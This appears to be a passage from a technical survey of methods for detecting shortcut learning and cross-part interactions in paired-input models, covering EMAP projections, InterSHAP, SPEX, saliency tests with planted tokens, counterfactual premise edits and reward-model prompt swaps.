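| Instagram, contextual relation of text and image | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter, whether text and image share content | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit, popularity | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter, sentiment (603 posts) | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter, sentiment (about 4,000 posts) | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

On the larger sentiment dataset, the best model is almost five points more accurate than the linear one. Removing its interactions by projection lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, so nearly all the improvement must come from better use of the text and the image separately. The projection noticeably reduces accuracy on only one task, by 2.4 points. On the other six, the model and its projection made the same prediction for more than 95% of the examples.

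A small loss does not rule out a joint shortcut that affects few examples. In SNLI, subject swaps such as man/woman occur in 1.9% of the training pairs. If they were equally common in a test set, a model that relied on them completely would lose at most 1.9 points in the projection. It therefore helps to calculate the loss separately for examples that contain a suspected pattern.

### The reliance on mismatched pairs

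Hessel and Lee suggest that EMAP would also work for the premise and hypothesis in NLI. The main difficulty is that the projection depends on pairs that aren't in the data. With 500 test examples, 499 of the 500 scores in each average come from mismatched pairs, such as a question about a clock tower and a photo of a tennis match. Models aren't trained to score such pairs sensibly.

Two models can therefore agree on every real example and still have different projections. Suppose two bits, one in each part of the input, are always equal in the data. A model that averages the bits and a model that computes their AND both give 0 when the bits are 0 and 1 when they are 1. EMAP leaves the averaging model's scores unchanged but shifts the AND model's scores by a quarter, because the AND model gives 0 rather than a half when the bits differ.

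The problem could be worse for SNLI, where models learn to treat both sentences as descriptions of the same photo. A trained model will probably label most random pairs of captions as contradictions. "Contradiction" would then have a high average score for every sentence, and the projected scores might favor it for most examples. Accuracy could fall to about a third, even though a hypothesis-only model, which is also additive, scores 67–72%. The drop would exaggerate how much the original model relies on interactions.

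The VQA v2 result may be partly exaggerated in this way. LXMERT's projected accuracy of 40.5% is lower than the 44.3% of an older model that sees only the question, though the two scores come from different test examples. EMAP finds the additive scores closest to the model's on all N² pairs, and these scores are not necessarily the best additive ones for the N real pairs. A separately trained additive model is a useful second comparison, and Hessel and Lee recommend reporting one along with the projection and the single-part baselines.

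EMAP also takes a lot of computation because of the number of pairs. A test set of 10,000 examples requires 100 million runs of the model. For their larger datasets, Hessel and Lee used random samples of 500 examples, at 250,000 runs per sample, and averaged the results.

### An interaction score for a single example

A simpler calculation requires only four runs of the model. Let f(a,b) be its score for an example with parts a and b, f(a) and f(b) its scores with only one of the parts, and f(neither) its score with both removed. The interaction is

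f(a,b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(neither).

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts the risk of death for brain tumor patients. The score is 0 with neither input, 0.4 with only the microscope image, 0.6 with only the gene activity data and 1.05 with both. The interaction is 1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.05, so the two inputs together add slightly more than the sum of what each adds alone.

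EMAP removes the same quantity. *MultiViz* (2022), a toolkit for inspecting models with several types of input, writes what EMAP removes as the model's score minus the two averages plus the grand mean. This is the formula above if "removing" part of the input means averaging over all the examples it could come from. For code words A and B, the interaction for "entailment" is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is the amount the projection took from the correct label's score.

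*MultiViz* also proposes a quicker calculation, which measures how the model's sensitivity to one part changes when the other part changes slightly. This second derivative is zero for every additive model, but it can also be zero for a model with interactions. A network built only from linear layers and ReLU is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, even if it computes XOR.

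A model's scores can be additive on one scale and not on another. If two independent clues each raise a label's probability from 50% to 80%, and together raise it to 94%, their effects are additive in log-odds. In probabilities, the interaction is 0.94 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.50 = −0.16, which is negative because a probability that is already high has little room to rise. Hessel and Lee avoid most of this problem by using the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities. Swift and colleagues use the logarithm of the risk for the same reason.

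Most models need some input in place of a removed part, and the choice of replacement affects how much interaction is measured. When Swift and colleagues used the dataset average, interactions made up 3.03% of one model's output. The figure was 3.51% when they used the part from a random other patient, and 12.13% when they used zeros. Zeros are unlike anything in the model's training data, so most of that apparent interaction is probably the model's reaction to unfamiliar input.

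### InterSHAP

The percentages in the tumor study come from InterSHAP, a measure that *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) introduced. It is based on the Shapley interaction index from game theory, which measures how much more two players achieve together than separately, averaged over which other players are present. With only two parts, there are no other players to average over, and the calculation reduces to three amounts: the change in the model's output from adding the first part alone, the change from adding the second alone, and the interaction. InterSHAP is the size of the interaction as a share of the total. In the example above, it is 0.05 / (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.05) = 4.8%.

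Swift and colleagues calculate 2.4% for this example because they count only half of the interaction. Their printed formula would give a model that computes XOR a score of 33%, but they report 99.7% for XOR data, so they probably used the original definition for their actual results.

Wenderoth and colleagues calculate the share for a whole dataset by first averaging each of the three amounts over the examples. Interactions in opposite directions can then cancel out. In XOR data, the two parts together raise the probability of label 1 in half of the examples and lower it in the other half, so the average interaction for label 1 is zero. The calculation therefore has to use the probability of the label the model predicts for each example.

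Wenderoth and colleagues compared InterSHAP with EMAP on four kinds of artificial data with about 100 features in each part. The table shows the results for a small neural network. The last column shows how many F1 points the network lost after the projection.

| Where the information about the label is | InterSHAP | Loss after EMAP |
|---|---|---|
| In one part only | 0.2% | 0 |
| Only in the combination (XOR) | 98.0% | 43.5 |
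| In both parts, repeated | 38.6% | 1.8 |
| Nowhere (random labels) | 57.8% | 0.6 |

The last row shows how the two measures differ. The network had nothing to learn, but it still gave its top label an average probability of 80%, and more than half of its behavior came from interactions. InterSHAP counts these interactions even though they are useless, while EMAP detects interactions only if removing them affects performance. A high InterSHAP value is therefore not evidence that the data contain a joint pattern. A shortcut that improves a model's test score should show up in both measures if it affects enough examples.

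InterSHAP is better than EMAP at finding interactions in small groups. Wenderoth and colleagues trained a network to recognize four types of blood-forming cells from their RNA and proteins. Interactions made up 1.9% of its behavior overall, and EMAP showed no loss in performance. But for the rarest type, with 97 of 7,132 cells, interactions accounted for most of the predicted probability, a pattern that an average over all the cells would have hidden. The exact share is uncertain because the test set probably had only about 15 of these cells.

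### Recent values and their sampling error

InterSHAP values on real data are usually low. Swift and colleagues tested four ways of combining the image and gene data, and interactions made up 3.0% to 4.8% of the output. Even the model that can combine the two only by multiplying their features scored just 3.7%. The model that predicted worst had the highest value, so interactions do not explain why the others predicted better.

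Two papers each use InterSHAP to check whether a new training method makes models combine their inputs more. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (Wen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate network meant to capture synergy. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) penalizes a model unless its combined prediction is better than the average of two single-part predictions. The values below are averages with standard deviations.

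| Dataset | Source | Without the new method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-Funny (humor in videos) | Wen and colleagues | 5.8% ± 2.1 | 7.3% ± 2.0 |
| MIMIC (hospital records) | Wen and colleagues | 1.3% ± 0.8 | 2.5% ± 1.3 |
| CREMA-D (acted emotions) | Chen and colleagues | 5.2% ± 1.3 | 10.3% ± 1.9 |
| AVE (events with sound) | Chen and colleagues | 4.7% ± 0.9 | 9.2% ± 1.3 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | Chen and colleagues | 12.1% ± 0.7 | 18.2% ± 1.1 |

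Wen and colleagues trained each model 15 times with different random starting points. On UR-Funny, the values vary by about two points from run to run, which is more than the average improvement of 1.5 points. The difference is still statistically significant over all 15 runs, but comparing single runs would show a worse result instead of an improvement roughly a quarter of the time.

They also tried two smaller test sets, with 686 and 138 examples, but concluded that the sampling error was too large for any comparison. Swift and colleagues tested their four models on only 115 patients, so the differences between the models deserve little confidence. The model with the highest value, 4.8%, scored only 1.05% in a separate cross-validation.

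Chen and colleagues also report how often a model is right when both of its single-part predictors are wrong. Their method raised this rate from 10% to 18% on one version of CREMA-D. But an additive model can also be right in such cases. Suppose one part gives three labels the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If the second label is correct, each part alone picks a wrong label, but the second label has the highest sum.

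### Searching for the words that interact

InterSHAP treats each part as a unit, so it can show that a premise and a hypothesis interact but not which words are responsible. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies the four-term formula to each pairing of a word with a small image patch, and averages the result over versions of the example in which other words and patches are hidden. A positive result means the word and the patch contribute more together than separately, and a negative one means they conflict or repeat each other.

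Checking every combination becomes impractical as the combinations get larger. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words but about 75 million sets of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids checking them all by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that each involves only a few words. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although both are negative words. SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative.

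SPEX describes the model's output as a sum of parity functions, one for each set of words, with a value of +1 if an even number of those words are present and −1 otherwise. The weight of a pair's parity function is a quarter of the four-term interaction, averaged over all ways of hiding the other words. SPEX estimates the largest weights in three steps:

1. Hide many different selections of words, chosen according to an error-correcting code, and run the model on each version. Error-correcting codes normally allow a receiver to reconstruct a message from a noisy signal.
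2. Sort the unknown weights into groups so that the results give the sum for each group. If only one weight in a group is large, the way the sum changes sign from one set of versions to the next reveals which words belong to it.
3. Subtract the weights found so far and repeat, because this may leave other groups with only one large weight.

SPEX works for inputs of about 1,000 words, while earlier methods for interactions could handle about 20. On HotpotQA, where a question can be answered only by combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles, the combinations SPEX found matched the sentences people had marked as necessary. Kang and colleagues also report that SPEX predicted the model's output for partly hidden inputs up to 20% better than methods that score words separately.

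SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find combinations of up to five among 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It hides random selections of words, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's output from which words remain, and reads the interactions off the trees. It relies on the observation that when a combination is important, smaller combinations within it usually are too. This was true more than 80% of the time in the sentiment and image-captioning examples that Butler and colleagues checked.

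This assumption should hold even for a pure joint shortcut, where neither code word is informative on its own, because hiding a word is different from replacing it with another code word. When A and B are both present, a model that has learned the code gives "entailment" a probability of 1. If either or both are hidden, the probability falls to 1/3. Hiding one word therefore has as large an effect as hiding both, so the trees should find the combination easily.

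The double negative is harder to detect. Hiding either "never" or "fails" makes the sentence negative, but hiding both may leave it positive. Each word's effect then roughly cancels out when averaged over all versions of the sentence, and only the pair has a large weight. Decision trees choose one word at a time, so they can easily miss such a pair.

Both methods explain one example at a time and look for any interacting words, including words in the same sentence. Searching for a joint shortcut would require running them on many examples, keeping the combinations with words from both parts, and counting which ones recur with the same label. A planted code would be easy to spot because it has only nine pairs. Lexical overlap would be much harder to recognize because it involves different words in every example.

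### Testing saliency methods with inserted tokens

Saliency methods are a cheaper and more common way to examine a model. They give each token a score for its importance to the prediction, usually displayed as highlighting. Bastings and colleagues planted their shortcuts to find out whether these methods highlight the right tokens. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one inserted token determines the label.
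- **Token in context:** one of two tokens determines the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens are present and their order determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues took BERT and LSTM models that had learned each shortcut and measured what share of the shortcut's tokens each method ranked in first place, for the single-token shortcut, or in the first two places, for the others. The table shows this share for short movie reviews. "Gradient" measures how strongly the output changes when a token changes slightly. "Gradient times input" multiplies the gradient by the token's numerical representation. Integrated gradients averages the gradient while gradually turning a neutral input into the real one, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for thousands of versions of the input with some tokens hidden.

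| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | BERT | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gradient | LSTM | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | BERT | 71% | 58% | 71% |
| Integrated gradients | LSTM | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LIME | BERT | 98% | 88% | 77% |
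| LIME | LSTM | 100% | 84% | 85% |

A method that reliably finds a single-token shortcut may still miss part of a two-token shortcut. Gradient times input always found the single token in the LSTM, but on longer reviews it found only 35% of the tokens in the context shortcut. The plain gradient found about half of the tokens in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, which would happen if it usually ranked one of the two at the top and missed the other. On a dataset of toxic comments, finding both tokens of the context shortcut required going down to rank 26 on average, compared with rank 2 for the single token.

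For BERT, the plain gradient was the best method by far, and Bastings and colleagues recommend it for finding simple combinations of tokens. They tested only a few settings of each method on two types of network, and they placed the shortcut tokens in a single text. The same test would work with one token in the premise and one in the hypothesis, but a method that finds combinations within one text may not find them as well across two.

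### Why a ranking does not show which tokens act together

Even a perfect ranking leaves out how the tokens work. Take two models that give a score of 0 when both tokens are missing and 1 when both are present:

| | Only the first token | Only the second token | Importance of each token | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Joint model | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

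A token's importance here is its Shapley value, the average of what it contributes when added first and when added second. In the additive model, each token contributes 0.5 either way. In the joint model, a token contributes nothing when added first and 1 when added second, which also averages 0.5. The highlighting would therefore be identical, although one model has two single-part shortcuts and the other has a joint one. If four tokens are highlighted, any of six pairs might act together, as might larger combinations.

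Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that saliency scores do not reveal interactions. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of saliency maps for models that compare images with text. Ranking tokens by saliency can still be a useful first step, because testing interactions among the ten highest-ranked tokens requires far fewer runs than searching the whole input.

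### A combination in use need not be a shortcut

A model that understands the comparisons about cheerfulness would get the same results as one that has memorized a two-label code. On balanced data, EMAP would reduce the accuracy of both to 50%, and InterSHAP would be close to 100% for both. LXMERT's 30-point loss on VQA v2 is likewise what one would hope to see if a model connects the question to the image.

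Methods that identify the interacting words give a person more evidence for judging whether a combination is a shortcut. If SPEX found that a prediction depends on the combination of "A" in the premise and "B" in the hypothesis, the shortcut would be obvious. The combination "never fails" is just as obviously part of the task. "Man" in the premise and "woman" in the hypothesis could be either, because a model that compares the subjects of the two sentences and a model that reacts to the two words wherever they appear may produce the same interaction on the same example.

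## Testing a trained model by changing one part of the input

A direct way to test whether a trained model relies on a shortcut is to change one part of an input, keep the other, and see whether the prediction changes as it should. The tester has to know the correct label after the change, unlike with the additive projection, which averages over all pairings without using correct labels. The tester also has to pick a change for which the task and the suspected shortcut imply different answers.

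For example, the premise "A boy in a large pool" contradicts the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool". If the premise is changed to "An empty pool behind a hotel", it entails the hypothesis. A model that compares the sentences should switch to "entailment", while one that relies on the phrase "nobody is" should keep answering "contradiction". An answer of "neutral" would fit neither explanation.

This kind of test can show that a model ignores the premise, but it can't rule out a joint shortcut, because a model that uses such a shortcut also reacts to changes in the premise.

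### A four-cell test for a joint shortcut

Friedman and colleagues edited input pairs to contain antonyms, such as black dogs in the premise and a white ball in the hypothesis, and these edits often made BERT predict "contradiction". The edits alone do not show whether BERT reacted to "white" or to the combination of "black" and "white". To distinguish the two, a test needs four versions of each example: one with neither word, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

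The table shows invented values for the average probability that four imaginary models assign to "contradiction". The correct label is "neutral" in every row.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Joint shortcut | Cue in hypothesis only | Separate cue in each part | No shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs splash around | The dogs chase a ball | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two **black** dogs splash around | The dogs chase a ball | 6% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
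| Two dogs splash around | The dogs chase a **white** ball | 7% | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| Two **black** dogs splash around | The dogs chase a **white** ball | 70% | 61% | 55% | 6% |

With a joint shortcut, only the "both" cell changes. A high value in that cell does not by itself show a joint shortcut, since the second and third models have one too. The four-term interaction is 70 − 6 − 7 + 5 = 62 points for the first model, 1 point for the second and zero for the other two.

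The correct label has to be the same in all four cells. If the cues were "man" and "woman" as the subjects of otherwise identical sentences, the "both" cell would really be a contradiction, and a model that does the task correctly would produce the same pattern as one with a joint shortcut. Putting an unrelated adjective wherever a color is missing also helps, because it keeps the four versions the same length.

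Some joint cues are always present in one of two forms, such as Ravichander and colleagues' sentence openings, which either match or differ. With these cues, the two matching cells should move in one direction and the two mismatched cells in the other. The interaction is still large, but no single cell stands out.

### Whether NLI models ignore the premise

Two studies changed inputs to test whether models trained on data with single-part shortcuts ignore the other part. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa on SNLI, where it scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They then picked test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. One author rewrote the premises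 by hand so that the correct label changed, and the other labeled the new pairs without seeing the intended answer.

One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl is walking an ox in a lush green field, which makes the pair a contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave the new correct label, with 50 examples for each change.

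| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

Overall, the model got 73% of the edited pairs right. A model that used only the hypothesis would have repeated its old answers and got nearly all of these pairs wrong. On 300 examples from a related task, where a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, accuracy was 75–76%.

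The 42% is a clear exception. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or detail, and the model may have treated these additions as signs of "neutral" whatever the premise said. Recognizing that a premise supports every detail of a hypothesis is also harder than noticing a conflict. Both explanations would fit if most of the 29 wrong answers were still "neutral", so telling the explanations apart would require equally detailed hypotheses without the typical phrases.

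To check the edits, Srikanth and Rudinger ran a word-counting model on both sentences. It scored only 16% on the edited SNLI pairs, which they take as evidence that no trivial word pattern reveals the new labels. But that model is essentially additive, so it could not have used a pattern across the two sentences, such as word overlap or a pair of opposites. The editing experiment shows that RoBERTa used the premise, but not whether it did so through inference or a joint shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger similarly say that using the full input is necessary for inference, and don't claim that it is sufficient.

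**Random replacements.** Writing new premises by hand limits the size of such a test. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated it for ten datasets and four tasks:

1. Run the model on the original examples and keep those where it predicts a relation between the parts, such as "entailment" or "paraphrase".
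2. Replace one part with the same part of a randomly chosen example.
3. Assume that the new parts are unrelated, so that the correct label is now "neutral", "not a paraphrase" or the equivalent.
4. Repeat this five times per example and calculate how often the prediction changes. This rate is the model's attentiveness.

In a manual check of 50 new pairs per dataset, the assumption in step 3 held for 92–100% of pairs in every dataset except SNLI. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because the assumption held for only 70% of its pairs, since two random SNLI captions often seem to describe the same person doing different things.

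The table gives their results for five datasets of sentence pairs, with the range across up to 12 models in the last column.

| Dataset | Most common label | Best model with one part | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 52.7% | 63.2% | 97–100% |
| MNLI | 35.4% | 61.7% | 47–82% |
| WANLI | 48.3% | 55.7% | 98–100% |
| Quora Question Pairs | 63.2% | 78.8% | 97–100% |
| PAWS | 55.8% | 58.6% | 79–100% |

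On MNLI, one sentence alone is informative about the label, and models often keep their answer when the premise changes. The T5 model least sensitive to the premise scored 60.9% with both sentences and 56.4% with the hypothesis alone, so it had learned little from the premise. One question alone is also informative in Quora Question Pairs, yet models trained on that dataset almost always respond when the other question changes. A model therefore does not necessarily rely on a shortcut in its training data.

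Elazar and colleagues' main example is SQuAD 2.0, where models are attentive even though a "question-only" model scores up to 98.5%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the question-only model also received a random passage with the correct answer pasted in, and the answer is easy to spot when the rest of the passage is about a different subject.

RoBERTa-base gave the right answer on 73% of Srikanth and Rudinger's edited SNLI pairs, and Elazar and colleagues also measured its attentiveness on MNLI at 73%. Srikanth and Rudinger emphasize that the model usually follows the premise, while Elazar and colleagues emphasize that it often doesn't. Both descriptions are accurate, but "they don't" in the title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper is too strong.

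For visual question answering, replacing the question changed about 90% of the answers, but replacing the image changed only 64–65%. Elazar and colleagues write that the models are more attentive to the images, but these figures suggest that the questions affect the answers more. Some answers that stayed the same after the image was replaced were still correct, because "no" is often right for a random new image. In the manual check, this happened in 4 of 25 cases.

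Attentiveness can also fall as accuracy rises. GPT-3's accuracy on MNLI rose from 53.7% with no examples in its prompt to 77.4% with nine, while its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. A model that tends to predict "neutral" gets high attentiveness for that reason alone, which may partly explain the 92.9%.

Random replacements are a poor test for joint shortcuts. Two unrelated sentences share few words, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever word overlap is high would change its answer almost every time and appear to use the full input. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the same model would fail on HANS. The near-perfect results on Quora Question Pairs could also come from word overlap.

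The proposed remedy is to add mismatched pairs labeled "neutral" to the training data. On MNLI, this raised a large T5 model's attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7% with no change in ordinary accuracy. But here too, the model could have learned only that sentences on different topics are neutral.

### Swapping images and sounds

Random replacement changes one part at a time. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* swaps images and sound clips, which makes it possible to measure an interaction as well. The paper's main data are questions about videos of musical performances, such as "Is there a cello sound?" Each test uses one video where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no".

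For each of the four combinations of image and sound, the answer margin m is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". In the formulas, the first letter gives the source of the image and the second gives the source of the sound, with o for the "yes" video and x for the "no" video.

- Sound effect: E<sub>A</sub> = ½[(m<sub>oo</sub> − m<sub>ox</sub>) + (m<sub>xo</sub> − m<sub>xx</sub>)]
- Image effect: E<sub>V</sub> = ½[(m<sub>oo</sub> − m<sub>xo</sub>) + (m<sub>ox</sub> − m<sub>xx</sub>)]
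- Interaction: ψ = ½(m<sub>oo</sub> − m<sub>ox</sub> − m<sub>xo</sub> + m<sub>xx</sub>)
- Shortcut Index: |E<sub>V</sub>| / (|E<sub>A</sub>| + |E<sub>V</sub>|)

For a question about sound, the index should be 0. A value of 0.5 means the image affects the answer as much as the sound does. The next table applies the formulas to the margins of three imaginary models.

| Image and sound | Uses only the sound | Uses both equally | Answers "yes" if they match |
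|---|---|---|---|
| Cello, cello | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cello, trumpet | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Trumpet, cello | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Trumpet, trumpet | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Sound effect | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Image effect | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shortcut Index | 0 | 0.5 | undefined |

The index is built only from the two separate effects, so it can't detect the last model's pure joint shortcut. Anyone who uses this design to look for joint shortcuts should also report the interaction.

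In the real tests, the index for questions about sound was between 0.42 and 0.57 for two model families under different prompts and stages of training, so the image mattered about as much as the sound. The interaction was smaller than either separate effect in every case, so the models mostly added up evidence from the two sources. For questions about the image, the index should be 1 but was between 0.72 and 0.80, so the models adjusted to the question, but not enough.

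Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers did not solve the problem. In an ordinary video the cello is both visible and audible, so a model earns the same reward whether it uses the image or the sound. Training on all four combinations did help, with labels taken from the sound for sound questions and from the image for image questions. On new questions, this reduced the index from 0.56 to 0.22, and the share of conflicting cases in which the generated answer followed the sound rose by 13.7 points. Training with one input missing left the index about twice as high as training on all four combinations.

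This design needs questions that name the input to use. The answer to "Is the cello in the video always playing?" depends on both inputs, so it is unknown when they are mismatched, and the paper leaves those combinations out of training. In NLI, every label depends on both sentences, so swapping premises between examples requires either new human labels or an assumption like the one Elazar and colleagues made.

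### Changing the prompt of a reward model

Reward models also take paired inputs. They score how good a response to a prompt is, and developers use the scores to train language models or to choose among responses. A reward model that used only the response could still give higher scores to fluent, well-organized text.

Xu, Dong and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025). A small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose one. Without a reward model, the Llama model solved 24.8% of the problems on average across four datasets. With one, the average was 35.2% when the reward model was given the right question, 32.2% when it was given no question, and 24.0% when it was given a question from another problem.

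About 70% of the benefit remained without the question, so the solution alone is often enough to judge its quality. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a text is consistent and do not really understand the problem. The result with the wrong question only weakly supports this. Every solution is wrong for a question it doesn't address, so even a perfect reward model would have no basis for choosing among them.

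Changing the numbers in a question caused the largest changes in reward. A model that checks the reasoning should react to this, but so should one that only checks whether the question's numbers also appear in the solution, which would be a joint shortcut. A better test would keep the numbers and change what the question asks. For a jar with 12 red and 5 blue marbles, "How many marbles are there?" could become "How many more red than blue marbles are there?" The correct answer changes from 17 to 7, but the question's numbers still match those in the old solution.

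Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, kept each response and replaced its prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." They then correlated the reward models' average score for the responses to each prompt with the average human rating. The correlations fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The reward models therefore used the prompt, although such a vague instruction may also be unlike the prompts they were trained on.

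Their full procedure includes more careful replacements: random prompts of similar length, prompts on similar topics, related tasks and paraphrases. A paraphrase should barely change the score, while a related but different task should lower it. A model that only matches topics would give both similar scores.

### How a model can exploit a counterexample set

A test set in which a shortcut is always wrong has its own weakness. For *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 video clips in which the speaker's words suggest the wrong sentiment, for instance because the speaker is sarcastic. The model must classify the sentiment as positive or negative. To choose the clips, the researchers had four language models read the transcripts and kept a clip only if at least three of them got the sentiment wrong. Three people then confirmed that the words were misleading and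 that the full clip made the sentiment clear.

A language model that saw only the transcripts scored 5.5% on these clips. Reversing each of its answers gives 94.4%, still without the video or sound. Words that always mislead are informative, as are planted cues that never name the correct answer. HANS avoids this problem because its overlap rules give the right answer for half of the pairs.

Wang and colleagues therefore added 280 clips in which the words are right and the face or gestures are misleading. The reversed answers score only 0.7% on these. A model has to do well on both sets, so it can't succeed by always following the words or always reversing them.

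The test doesn't rule out every trivial strategy, because the labels are unbalanced. Always answering "negative" scores 61.9% on the first set and 83.6% on the second. One version of the model that Wang and colleagues propose scored 63.0% and 84.8%, which is little evidence that it uses the video. Another version scored 61.7% and 93.6%, so it did better than the constant answer only on the second set. Equal numbers of positive and negative clips in each set would have fixed this.

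Comparing the same clips with and without the transcript is more informative, because the mix of labels stays the same. Three models got 61–69% of the first set right from the silent video. Adding the transcript lowered their accuracy to 13–22%. On the second set, it raised their accuracy from 41–61% to 98–99%. The models evidently relied on the words in both cases. They are small open models that are no longer state of the art. Wang and colleagues also chose the clips because the words mislead language models, so the size of the drop doesn't apply to videos in general.

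Srikanth and Rudinger's edited pairs have a milder form of the same weakness, since every edit changed the correct label. With three labels, a model that ruled out the hypothesis-only answer and picked randomly between the other two would score about 50%, still well below RoBERTa's 73%. RoBERTa had never trained on the edited pairs, so it could not have learned from them that the original label was always wrong. A model trained on such pairs could learn this, unless the training data also included edits that leave the label unchanged.
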